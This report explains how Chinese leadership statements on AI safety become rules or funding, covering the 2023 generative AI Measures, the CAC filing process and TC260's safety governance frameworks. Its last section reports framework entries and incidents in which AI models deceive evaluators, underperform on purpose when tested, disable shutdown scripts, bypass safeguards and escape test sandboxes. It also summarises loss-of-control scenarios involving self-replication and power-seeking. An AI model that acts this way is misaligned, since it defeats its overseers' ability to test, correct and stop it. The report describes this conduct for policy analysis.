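# How leadership statements on AI safety lead to research funding or regulation in China

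## How a statement from the top becomes a budget or a rule

China's Communist Party sets political priorities, and ministries, regulators and research funders turn them into regulation and spending. Artificial intelligence has been one of those priorities since 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan for developing it. Since at least 2018, Xi Jinping, the Party's general secretary and China's president, has also asked for AI to be safe and under control. In Chinese official usage, that demand covers risks ranging from chatbots that produce forbidden political content to future systems that people might be unable to stop.

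A leadership statement on AI safety signals a priority, but it doesn't by itself fund research or oblige companies to do anything. That takes action by a body with a budget or legal powers, and the result depends heavily on which body acts.

### The signals, ranked

No statute ranks the leadership's statements, so readers have to rank them by who is speaking and how much work each text assigns to a named office.

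Xi's statements carry the most political weight. He makes them in speeches and at Politburo study sessions, where the Party's two dozen or so top leaders hear an expert lecture and Xi then sets out the Party's position. State media publish a summary, and officials across the country study it. The summary seldom includes a deadline, a budget or the name of the ministry responsible.

A plenum decision comes from the Central Committee, the body of about 200 full members that elects the Politburo. Its authority is close to that of Xi's speeches, but it is more practical because it lists reforms for the bureaucracy to carry out. At the July 2024 plenum, for example, the Party resolved to establish a system for supervising and regulating AI safety. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of government-linked safety bodies, found that the system did not yet seem to exist.

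The Five-Year Plan ranks below these. The Central Committee proposes its main lines, the government drafts it and the legislature approves it. Ministries and provinces then write their own plans under it. The 15th plan covers 2026 to 2030. The premier's work report, delivered to the legislature each March, covers only the year ahead, but the State Council then divides its tasks among the ministries. A minister's remarks at a press conference or forum rank last. They commit at most the minister's own ministry, though they can be good evidence of what it is about to do.

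More authoritative statements do not necessarily give more specific instructions. A line from Xi reaches every office in the country without giving any of them a task, while a ministry may become responsible for carrying out a routine sentence in a work report within weeks of its release.

### Clear orders and vague ones

Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, has studied what such differences in wording do inside the bureaucracy. Earlier scholars mostly held that Beijing governs by vague guidelines and slogans. Ang's answer is that central leaders deliberately mix vague orders with clear ones, to give officials room on some matters and to discipline them on others. She first distinguished three kinds of directive: red, black and grey. Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, a paper that Ang co-wrote,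 added yellow and charcoal. Each colour asks something different of the official who receives it:

- Red forbids. The official has to stop the conduct, as with a ban on diverting subsidy funds.
- Black authorises. The official may go ahead, knowing that the centre approves.
- Yellow demands. The official must reach a target, and the result will count in performance reviews.
- Charcoal urges flexible action. The official should pursue the goal, but through pilots and in a way that suits local conditions.
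- Grey leaves the matter open. The official has to weigh the pros and cons and decide.

Three trained coders who applied the scheme separately reached an agreement score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Sun and colleagues then trained a language model on 6,000 hand-labelled paragraphs to label a collection of 337,056 documents. The model was weaker on prohibitions than on other directives (0.68 against 0.91 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms), so counts of red lines based on its labels are less reliable. The collection ends on 13 March 2023 and consists of laws, regulations and ministerial rules, not speeches. The study therefore provides categories for reading later statements about AI, but it does not measure those statements.

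Under those categories, a call to "ensure that AI is safe" is grey at best. It forbids nothing specific and isn't addressed to anyone in particular. An official could comply equally well by holding a seminar or by issuing a regulation. Ang expects vague wording where a field is new and the leadership is unsure what it wants, and red lines where political stability or national security is at stake. AI fits both descriptions, so the same document can contain clear prohibitions on content and loose encouragement on everything else. One difficulty with her account is that outsiders can't tell whether a sentence is vague because leaders wanted it that way or because the ministries could not agree.

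### One word for safety and security

Leadership statements on AI safety are vague partly because *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", and Chinese officials don't need to choose between them. Translators can render the standard Party phrase *quebao rengong zhineng anquan, kekao, kekong* (确保人工智能安全、可靠、可控) as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable".

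The Chinese sentence can be translated as "ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable" or as "ensure that AI is secure, reliable and controllable". With "safe", it is about engineering, and means that AI systems should not cause accidents and that the people who run them should be able to stop them. With "secure", it is about protecting the state from foreign governments that might cut off the chips or tamper with the software. "Controllable" then means that China should control the supply of technology it depends on.

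Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, cited in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, concludes that the Party has historically used the phrase mainly to mean national security and sovereign control. *Anquan* in a leader's speech can also express concern about runaway AI, but reading every use that way would overstate how often leaders raise that concern.

The ambiguity of *anquan* carries over into technical work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute, runs a testing platform called FlagEval with a category for "Safety and values". Tests in that category check for content that helps with cyberattacks, discloses private information, or "maliciously slanders the CCP", the Chinese Communist Party. A budget line or rule on *anquan* may cover any of these, so only the topics listed under it show which kind of safety is involved.

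### Who can bind, who can spend, who can only advise

Party commissions and senior figures with their own portfolios sit between the top leaders and the agencies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 analysis of the agencies that would take part in talks between the United States and China on AI, describes how responsibilities are divided among them. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, holds a position in the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which oversees the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees public finance, economic planning and science policy. Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing oversees industry, including the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). This is an outside reading of a system that discloses little about itself, but it makes clear that AI does not fall under a single chain of command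 from Xi.

The CAC matters most for AI among the bodies that can bind companies. It regulates online content, algorithms and data, and it reviews generative AI services before companies may offer them to the public. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, the CAC would probably be the body to keep a model off the market if the authorities ever did so on safety grounds. The CAC is also the country's chief online censor, and its director is a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department. It is therefore well placed to act on *anquan* in the sense of controlling content, but less obviously so in the sense of how very capable models behave.

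MIIT sets industrial policy and works on technical standards. Its think tank and testing body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), evaluates models but cannot ban them. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning commission, coordinates investment and computing infrastructure. It has gained influence over AI policy, but Asia Society finds that it focuses on data centres and industry rather than the safety of frontier models. MIIT, the NDRC and the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) can each issue binding rules within their own fields.

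The main power of the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) is over funding. It shapes research policy and supervises national research programmes. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) funds basic research and has no authority over companies. City governments also provide funding. Beijing's municipal government and MOST jointly fund the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and by late 2024 both Beijing and Shanghai had set up bodies with "AI safety" in their names. Cities can also legislate within their own territory, though a later national law overrides any local provision that conflicts with it.

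The legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), formally ranks above all of these. It and its Standing Committee pass laws, and the full congress approves the central budget. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, is at the bottom. It writes most of China's AI safety standards but has no research budget and cannot punish anyone.

This list includes no agency for frontier risk. Asia Society concludes that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating such risks and has authority across the fields they affect. The CAC knows it is expected to act when Xi speaks about harmful content, but several offices could take up his statements about losing control of AI and none is required to.

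### The ladder of instruments

The National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2023) fixes who may make which kind of rule and which kind prevails in a conflict. Two further texts settle much of what each rule can do to an offender: the State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on applying the Administrative Penalty Law, and *新行政处罚法理解与适用工作指引*, a guide to the same law for officials in Guangdong province. With the technical standards and guidance documents added, the ladder looks like this:

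| Instrument | Issued by | Penalty behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Any penalty, including prison |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Fines and other administrative penalties, but no loss of liberty |
| Departmental rule | Ministries, commissions and regulators such as the CAC | Penalties from a parent law or regulation; without one, small fines |
| Local regulation | People's congresses of provinces and larger cities | Fines, loss of permits or closure, within the locality |
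| Mandatory standard | State Council or a body it authorises | None of its own; other laws punish the sale of products that fail it |
| Recommended standard | National standards authorities, from drafts by committees such as TC260 | None, unless a rule or regulator relies on it |
| Guidance framework, opinion or notice | Ministries, committees | None |

Most binding Chinese rules on AI are departmental rules. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not use such a rule to add to anyone's obligations unless it has grounds in a law or in a State Council regulation, decision or order. A speech by Xi does not provide those grounds. The same law places all legislation under the Party's leadership, so a regulator is unlikely to ignore him, but its drafters still need a legal text to cite. They can move fast if a suitable parent law already exists, but otherwise they have to wait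 for one or write something softer.

Departmental rules can also set only limited fines. If a law or administrative regulation already fines the conduct, the rule must stay within that range. If neither does and the need is urgent, the State Council lets a ministry set a fine of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the conduct endangers life, health or financial security and has done harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval. These sums are small for a large AI company. The CAC's power over market access is a greater threat, because a company cannot lawfully open its service to the public until it completes the CAC's registration and security assessment (the "filing").

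Several agencies often sign one rule because Article 92 requires departments that share responsibility for a matter to write a rule jointly or ask the State Council for a regulation. Departmental rules also rank equally, so the CAC cannot overrule MIIT by issuing its own rule.

Laws take longer. By default, a bill goes through three reviews at separate sessions, which usually takes six to fourteen months according to NPC Observer, a website that follows the legislature. The Standing Committee can pass a bill after two reviews if there is broad agreement, or after one if the bill is narrow or there is an emergency. Drafting comes before any of these reviews, so a law that passes three months after a speech was almost certainly in preparation before the speech.

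Less authoritative documents can discuss more because they require less. In February 2024 TC260 published technical guidance on testing generative AI, which encouraged companies to consider long-term risks such as deception and self-improvement but gave no tests for them. The committee then began to turn the guidance into a national standard, which carries more authority, and *Chinese AISI Counterparts* records that the May 2024 draft no longer contained that passage. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check how authoritative a document is before treating its wording as policy.

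Much of what ministries publish after a leader speaks consists of opinions, notices and action plans. These documents can assign tasks to officials and promise support to companies, but the State Council says they may not set administrative penalties and that any penalties they contain are void.

### The separate route for money

Research funding follows a different path, which places no obligations on companies. A ministry or foundation first creates a multi-year programme on a subject such as next-generation AI. It then publishes an application guide for the programme, which lists the topics it will fund and usually the size and length of the grants. Researchers submit proposals, reviewers rank them and the funder announces the awards.

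Whoever writes the application guide has to turn a political phrase into a research question. An official can repeat "safe, reliable and controllable" in a programme's preamble without defining it or committing money to it. The guide's writer must decide whether it means aligning a model with human values, protecting a network from intruders or filtering text, and must set money aside for that choice over the others.

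The NSFC's main round runs once a year, normally with a guide in January, applications in March and results in August. A statement that Xi makes in April will miss that year's round and would first show up in the guide of the following January. The foundation can also issue special calls between rounds, so a quick reaction is more likely to appear in those.

State laboratories receive core funding as well as competitive grants, and this money pays for staff and computers whatever the project. The Beijing Academy, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen all get their money mainly or wholly from the state. Safety is not the Shanghai laboratory's stated focus, but its researchers have built SALAD-Bench, a set of tests for, among other things, whether a model helps with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A director can start such work without a call for proposals,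 so core funding can be redirected after a leader's statement faster than grants can. It is also much harder to trace, because a laboratory's total budget does not show how much went to safety.

### Four possible outcomes

In this report, funding means money that a named public body has committed to technical work on AI safety, in a published call for proposals, an award or a budget. Speeches in favour of more research don't count, nor do programmes that mention safety in their titles but list only content filtering or network defence as topics.

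A research agenda changes when researchers take up different questions, with or without new money. The change shows in what they publish and test and in the institutes they set up. This outcome is the hardest to trace back to a statement from the top, because Chinese scientists also read foreign papers, respond to new models and worry about the risks themselves. Some of them advise the leadership, so they can also influence it.

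A tighter rule means a new or stricter obligation with some consequence for not meeting it. Laws, administrative regulations, departmental rules and mandatory standards all qualify. A recommended standard qualifies only once a regulator makes it a condition for something companies need, such as the CAC's filing. A voluntary framework does not qualify, even if it describes severe risks.

For each of these, the order of events is not enough to show that the statement caused what followed. If the responsible agency had already published a draft, or the funder had already written its guide, the leader may have been endorsing work in progress. The evidence is stronger when the later document cites the statement, repeats wording that was new in it, or comes from a body that the leader assigned the task in that statement.

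The fourth outcome is no observable change. Enough time has passed for a funding round or a rule-making process to finish, but the public record shows no money, shift in research or new obligation that fits the statement. Officials may still have acted through an internal instruction, a phone call to a company or a grant in a programme that publishes nothing. All three are possible in China's system, so an empty record is weaker evidence of inaction in a field close to national security than in one where ministries routinely publish.

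## The 2023 rules on generative AI

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By April 2023 the CAC had published a draft rule for services of that kind, and in July it issued the final version, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Politburo spoke about general AI while the CAC was still collecting comments on the draft. This is therefore a rare case in which versions of the same rule from before and after a leadership statement can be compared.

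### From April to August

The draft came out on 11 April, and the public had until 10 May to comment (China Daily, 2023). Much of it extended powers that the CAC already had. Since March 2022, the agency had required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion. The draft applied this requirement, and an older security assessment for online services, to every generative AI product offered to the public.

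On 28 April the Politburo held a meeting on the economy. Xinhua's *Chinese leadership analyzes economic situation, work* (2023) is mostly about weak demand, housing and local government debt, with a single sentence on AI. The leaders called for attention to developing general AI and preventing risks, and for an environment that favours innovation. They didn't specify the risks or assign the work to an agency. In *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, an essay for the research organisation GovAI, Heide notes that no earlier Politburo summary had promoted general AI. He adds that the Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI, so the leaders may have meant ordinary chatbots.

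The CAC's leadership approved the Measures on 23 May, less than two weeks after the comment period closed. The order in the State Council's gazette is dated 10 July and carries the names of seven agency heads, starting with the CAC's director. Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at the firm Han Kun, say the Measures were published on 13 July and were substantially revised after public feedback. The Measures took effect on 15 August.

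### What the final text loosened

The English wording of the draft below follows *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (Huang, Toner and colleagues, 2023).

| Point | Draft, April 2023 | Interim Measures, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI products, and services to the public in mainland China | Services to the public in mainland China only |
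| Accuracy of output | Content must be true and accurate | Provider must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Provider must be able to ensure that data are true, accurate, objective and diverse | Provider must take effective measures to improve the data on those points |
| Correction | Filter the content, and retrain the model within three months so that it does not recur | Stop and remove illegal content promptly, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
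| Penalties where no other law sets one | Warning and order to correct; in serious cases suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warning and order to correct; in serious cases suspension |

The change in scope matters most for frontier safety. The final text expressly exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train and test a model of any capability in-house without coming under the Measures. The change may partly be a clarification, because the Chinese wording of the draft can also be read as covering research and development only when it served a public product.

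The CAC replaced the draft's requirement that output be accurate with a requirement that companies try to make it accurate. Language models produce some false statements however carefully a company builds them. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan (2025) call the draft's standard "effectively impossible" to meet.

The final Measures loosened the draft's rule on correction by removing the three-month deadline and limiting the duty to illegal content. The draft had covered anything that broke the Measures, including simple factual errors. But the final version also added a duty for providers to report to the authorities.

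Removing the fine changed little, since its maximum was only the usual limit for a departmental rule. Penalties under the Cybersecurity Law and other statutes still apply.

Among smaller changes, the final text dropped the draft's requirement that every user register under a real identity, and it limited providers' duty to guard users against addiction to minors. The CAC also narrowed the filing requirement, on paper, to services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning those that could shape opinion or bring people together to act.

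The CAC conceded least on political content. It removed a vague ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order, but it kept the bans on content that incites subversion or separatism and added one on content that harms national security or damages the country's image. It also gave itself the power to have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

### What the Politburo can have changed

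The Politburo's statement did not cause the rule, since the draft was already public. Work on the draft had probably begun earlier. Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* describes how two earlier AI rules circulated through the CAC's bureaus and then other ministries before publication. If the generative AI draft took the same path, officials across the government had read it before 11 April.

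There is still some evidence that the statement influenced the revision. The government's question-and-answer text on the Measures gives three reasons for issuing them, and the first is to carry out Xi's instructions, with the Politburo sentence quoted in full. The final version also adds articles on sharing computing power, opening up public data for training and supporting domestic chips and software, which fit the Politburo's call for innovation. However, officials explaining a finished rule have an incentive to present it as the leader's wish, so the citation would be stronger evidence if no draft had existed before the statement.

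There were other pressures for a softer rule. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, and that technology companies lobbied quietly. Baidu, which had opened a limited version of its Ernie Bot chatbot a month before the draft, was the most active company. The economy was also weak, with youth unemployment above 20 percent in June 2023. The NDRC, the planning commission, appears directly after the CAC in the final text's list of signatories, which Singer and Sheehan treat as a sign of its influence over the outcome.

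New signatories had changed an earlier rule without any such statement from the Politburo. When the market regulator co-signed the CAC's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms, the final version included a new clause against monopolistic practices, which Sheehan attributes to that agency. The NDRC may have added the articles on computing power and data in the same way.

The Politburo, the companies and the NDRC all favoured development, and the public record doesn't show how much each influenced the revision. The Politburo's statement probably helped those who were already arguing for a looser text. If so, it helped to relax the rule on accuracy and to exempt research, even though it also warned about risk. It is hard to find anything in the revision that resulted from the warning.

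The statement had a clearer effect on Beijing's city government. Within weeks the city issued two plans with "general artificial intelligence" in their titles, a term that had just appeared in a Politburo summary for the first time. The plans dealt mostly with the supply of training data and with computing power, including subsidies and a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business. They also called for tests of large models, developed by independent bodies, and for more research on "intent alignment", or making a model do what its users intend. Heide reports no budget for that research.

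### How a provider files

Article 17 of the Measures takes one sentence to require a security assessment and an algorithm filing. Regulators and the standards committee TC260 worked out the procedure over the following two years. It now runs roughly as follows:

1. The provider works out which procedure applies. A company offering its own model to the public has to go through the national filing. An app that calls a model which another company has already filed only needs to register with the local cyberspace office.
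2. The provider checks its training data and tests the model against TC260's technical document.
3. It writes up the results. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a newsletter article on the filing business, describes a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords in 31 risk categories.
4. It submits the file through the local cyberspace office. Officials ask questions and may send the company back to change the model.
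5. Once the CAC accepts the filing, the provider can launch, and must display the model's name and filing number in the product.

TC260 released a draft of the technical document in October 2023 and the finished guideline, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. A more detailed national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. Duan's *China AI Note*, a summary of Chinese AI law as of February 2026, lists the requirements it added, which cover refusing inappropriate questions, regularly updating the test questions, and models that run on a user's own device. The standard is only recommended, but Duan explains that officials refer to such documents when they judge a filing. A company that ignored it would therefore risk its launch.

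TC260's October 2023 draft proposed numerical pass marks. Objectionable material had to make up less than 4 per cent of each training dataset, and more than 90 per cent of a model's answers to prompts on sensitive subjects, such as ideology, politics, race and gender, had to be acceptable. The draft also regulated how often a model could refuse to answer on sensitive subjects, so a company could not pass by building a chatbot that declined to discuss politics.

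Testers therefore have to check whether a model answers forbidden questions and whether it refuses harmless ones. The number of questions can range from 20,000 to 70,000, according to ChinaTalk, which cites the *Wall Street Journal*.

Chinese law normally treats a filing (*bei'an*, 备案) as a notice to the government rather than a request for permission. Sheehan found that in 2023 officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, which turned the filing into something close to a licence. The Measures do not say that officials may do this.

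Vendors told ChinaTalk to expect reviews to take two to five months. Beijing officials said in February 2026 that individual guidance for companies had cut the city's average to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

The number of filings has risen every year. The CAC accepted 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024, by Singer and Sheehan's count, and 446 in 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* puts the total at 796 on 28 February 2026. Its *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* records another 72 in March and April, bringing the total to 868. By then, about 530 apps built on filed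 models had registered locally. Larger figures, such as ChinaTalk's "more than 6,000", also count algorithms registered under the older rules.

Growth on this scale shows that companies comply and that the CAC is not using the filing to keep the field small. It doesn't show how many models officials rejected or how many companies gave up.

Services that skip the filing procedure can face enforcement. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to Han Kun Law Offices (2023). The operator's notice mentioned tighter government rules on generative AI, but the operator based the removals on the earlier deepfake regulation and missing licences, so the Measures were at most part of the reason. In a later campaign, the CAC and other agencies targeted generative AI products that lacked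 a filing, according to Duan.

### What the tests look for

Most of the known tests concern what a chatbot says. According to ChinaTalk, the 31 risk categories include political sensitivity, violence and discrimination, and a filing would fail if, for example, the chatbot said that Taiwan is an independent country or described what happened at Tiananmen in 1989. Singer and Sheehan report that CAC teams that audited models also concentrated on politically sensitive questions.

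TC260-003 requires more of services used in medical information, psychological counselling, automated control and critical infrastructure, whose providers must take measures against wrong or unhelpful answers. These reliability requirements concern safety in the ordinary engineering sense, though they address present-day errors.

The rules and guidance give very little space to dangerous capabilities. TC260-003, the February 2024 guidance, mentioned long-term risks but set no tests for them. These risks include deception, self-improvement, self-replication and misuse for cyber, biological or chemical weapons, according to *AI Policy in China*, a 2024 talk by Ng, a researcher at the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. A company could therefore fail its filing over its model's answers about Taiwan, but the guidance set no pass mark for the weapons risk of answers about nerve agents. Enforcement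 appears to follow the same priorities. Leading Chinese models have done badly on outside tests of weapons misuse, and ChinaTalk saw little reaction from regulators.

Ng counters that the procedure could serve other purposes. Developers already have to assess their models and submit the results, so the CAC could add a test of whether a model will help with biological weapons without building a new system. This looks legally feasible for public services, since TC260 can revise a standard far more easily than the legislature can pass the general AI law it has long discussed. The test would still not cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which the CAC exempted in July 2023.

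### A market in compliance

Small companies face the same paperwork as Alibaba, and other businesses now sell them help with it. ChinaTalk's reporter contacted sellers on Taobao, China's largest shopping site, posing as a student start-up that had adapted one of Alibaba's models. They quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) for a generative AI filing, and noticeably less for registering a recommendation algorithm. One vendor promised to write the documents in 15 working days while the client adjusted the model, and to refund the fee if the CAC rejected the application.

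The refund shows that these customers are paying for the CAC's acceptance. They also want it because many cities require a filing for grants, research reimbursements or subsidised computing. Few of these subsidies are automatic, but the largest run to millions of yuan, far more than a vendor's fee.

Specialist firms offer testing and monitoring as well as help with paperwork. BotSmart sells tests of "ideological alignment" and uses its own model to grade other models' answers. RealAI attacks its clients' models to find weaknesses, monitors them after launch, and publishes research on loss of control. Baidu, ByteDance and NetEase have added similar services, often by extending their cybersecurity products.

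Estimates of the market's size are not very reliable. In a white paper, BotSmart valued the market at 89 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in 2024 and forecast 242 billion by 2028. BotSmart described this as growth of 22.3 per cent a year, but the two figures imply about 28 per cent. The company also has an obvious interest in a high estimate. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast because companies that build on an open model that has already passed review have less left to test.

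The prices and refund terms are better evidence that the rule changed what companies do. Vendors charge by type of filing and market their services around the CAC's requirements. Western firms that test AI models have no comparable captive demand. The Chinese vendors mostly sell keyword lists, political test questions and documents, because those are what the CAC examines. Zhipu AI, one of China's leading developers, has said that it also uses NetEase's services to check its models for dangerous capabilities before release, a check the filing rules do not specifically require.

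## The 2024 plenum decision and the safety frameworks

The CAC's filing system mostly checks what a chatbot says to the public. In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee called for an "AI safety supervision and regulation system", which could reach further. Less than two months later TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework, whose long list of risks includes AI trying to seize control from humans. TC260 has issued a new version every September since. The frameworks are not binding, but some of their recommendations have become part of technical standards, and companies have to follow at least one of those standards.

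### Half a sentence in a 50-page decision

The Central Committee met from 15 to 18 July 2024 and adopted a decision containing 300 reforms to be completed by 2029. Bit Wise, in *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum*, finds four mentions of AI in the decision. In three of them, the Party wants to promote AI as a strategic industry, cooperate on it with other countries, and improve how the state develops and manages generative AI. The fourth is the safety clause (建立人工智能安全监管制度), the second half of a sentence that begins with cybersecurity. The English wording quoted above comes from China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and official language.

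The sentence is in the decision's section on national security, in an article on public safety that also covers disaster relief, workplace accidents, food and drugs, and biosecurity. Generative AI appears in a separate passage on cyberspace and public opinion. This suggests that the drafters saw AI safety as a matter of supervising hazards, separate from controlling content. But the same sentence also mentions cybersecurity, so it is unclear, as it often is with *anquan*, whether they meant safety or security.

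Sheehan, quoted in Bit Wise, called the clause "the clearest indication we've seen" that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. But the clause contains few of the details an official would need to act on it. The Central Committee didn't assign the task to a ministry or specify which AI systems and risks the regulation should cover. The word for "system", *zhidu* (制度), could mean a law, a licensing procedure or working practices inside the CAC. The only deadline is the one that applies to all 300 reforms.

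### Three versions of one framework

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) came out on 9 September 2024. Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, and TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026. The CAC guided the work on all three. Each version has principles, a risk classification, technical countermeasures, governance measures for the authorities, and guidelines for people who build and use AI.

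| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Inherent; application | Inherent; application; derivative | The same three, with new headings for agents, robots and AI-driven cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | The last of the ethical risks, as a future possibility | Also a governance principle | A principle, with deception and sandbox escape listed as present flaws in models |
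| Grading of risks | Proposed, without levels | Five levels, based on three factors | Five levels, based on the same factors |
| Guidelines for developers | Ten points | Arranged by stage of the life cycle | Arranged by stage, with an appendix on agents |

Inherent risks come from flaws in the model, its training data or the hardware and software it runs on. Application risks arise when people misuse AI or when it fails in use. The third category, derivative risks, covers effects on society. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, gives job losses, energy use and threats to education as examples in its summary, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

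*Anquan* covers all of this, as well as some things that few foreign safety researchers would include. TC260 has listed the supply chain among AI's inherent risks in every version of its framework, because other countries may restrict exports of chips and software. Version 1.0 also warned of "cognitive warfare" and threats to ideological security. OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary, finds that both warnings remain in version 3.0 and contrasts the list with the American debate, which centres on how powerful a model is.

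The drafters have also responded to the spread of open models, which anyone can download and modify. Chinese companies were releasing many of them by 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes version 2.0 as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of such models. TC260 warned that a flaw in an open model can spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could train malicious versions. It proposed only to "strengthen" the assessment of how flaws spread. In version 3.0 the committee added that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that nobody can patch every copy. It also criticised closed models, saying that their makers design the safeguards alone and outsiders can't check them.

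### Loss of control

In 2024 TC260 speculated briefly about loss of control, writing that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to take control from humans. It listed this last among the ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. Its countermeasures for these risks were filtering data and outputs for discrimination and equipping AI in critical sectors with emergency controls, which would do little about a system that copies itself onto other computers.

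The 2025 version added a scenario in which a system's intelligence leaps suddenly before it begins to seek resources and power, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The drafters also made "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" one of the framework's governance principles, and suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. They began an appendix on trustworthy AI with human control, and asked that people keep the final decision at critical stages.

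By 2026 TC260 was writing about incidents that had already happened. Version 3.0 lists behaviour that departs from expectations among the inherent risks of models. A model may obtain permissions it was not given, get around safeguards, deceive its evaluators or hide what it can do. A box beside the entry cites industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, and of models that deliberately did worse once they detected a test. In other reported cases, models broke out of a test environment and into outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 doesn't name any company, but the last example closely matches the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI agents. In August, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, also got past a testing sandbox run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

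Now that deception is listed as an existing model flaw rather than a distant possibility, engineers can test for it and regulators can ask for the results, which they can't do with speculation about self-awareness. The preface to 3.0 also discusses self-improving AI and the possibility that the speed and direction of progress might outrun human foresight and control.

Version 1.0 of the framework warned that AI could help non-experts make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advised developers to keep sensitive material in those fields out of the training data. Version 2.0 added that terrorists might obtain such knowledge through retrieval, where a model looks up documents while it answers. It repeated the advice about training data, but leaving a document out of training does not stop a model from retrieving it later.

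### Grading and what developers should do

Grading began as a 2024 proposal by TC260, which suggested that the authorities classify AI systems by function and use, and set up a testing regime based on the level of risk. TC260 also proposed registering any system whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold. This might have covered the powerful in-house models that the CAC had exempted from the 2023 rules, but TC260 gave no figure for the threshold.

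Version 2.0 added a five-level risk scale, from low to "extremely serious". It grades a system by how intelligent it is, what it is for and how widely people use it. A bank's customer-service bot and a control system for a power grid would presumably receive very different grades. The scale is less suited to frontier models, since a highly capable model that only its developer uses would score low on breadth of use. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors, and OhmyNews reports that the five levels remain and that detailed rules will come later from each industry.

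The ten points for developers in 1.0 were mostly good engineering practice, such as securing the training environment, checking for bias, finding reliable alignment methods, keeping earlier versions to fall back on, and testing regularly. Developers would choose the tests and write the reports themselves, and the ten points did not require them to send the results to a regulator. A separate list for service providers, which run the finished product, called for reporting safety incidents to the authorities.

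In 2025 TC260 reorganized the advice by stage, from research and deployment to operation and use. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a newsletter article, reports more than 30 measures, including checks on third-party tools before deployment and logs of system activity afterwards.

The 2026 version adds more outside checking. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a state media report, quotes Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft this version. He describes a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks. According to OhmyNews's summary, the appendix on agents would give each agent its own identity and only the permissions it needs. A person would have to approve high-risk actions, and operators would withdraw an agent's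 credentials when they retire it.

Much of this system does not exist yet. Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, told the same state broadcaster that China still lacks routine professional testing of training data for contamination, of open-source components for backdoors, and of the strength of models' safeguards. TC260 had called for a testing system two years earlier.

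### Which signal came first

The plenum decision became public in late July 2024, about seven weeks before version 1.0 of the framework. China Media Project suggested that the framework might clarify what the decision had left vague. But all three versions came out during China's annual Cybersecurity Week, so TC260 would probably have aimed for September whatever the Central Committee decided.

Seven weeks is also a short time to produce a document that sets out 26 risks with countermeasures and has an official English translation. According to Geopolitechs, TC260 collected input from across the AI field. The committee had very likely begun work well before July.

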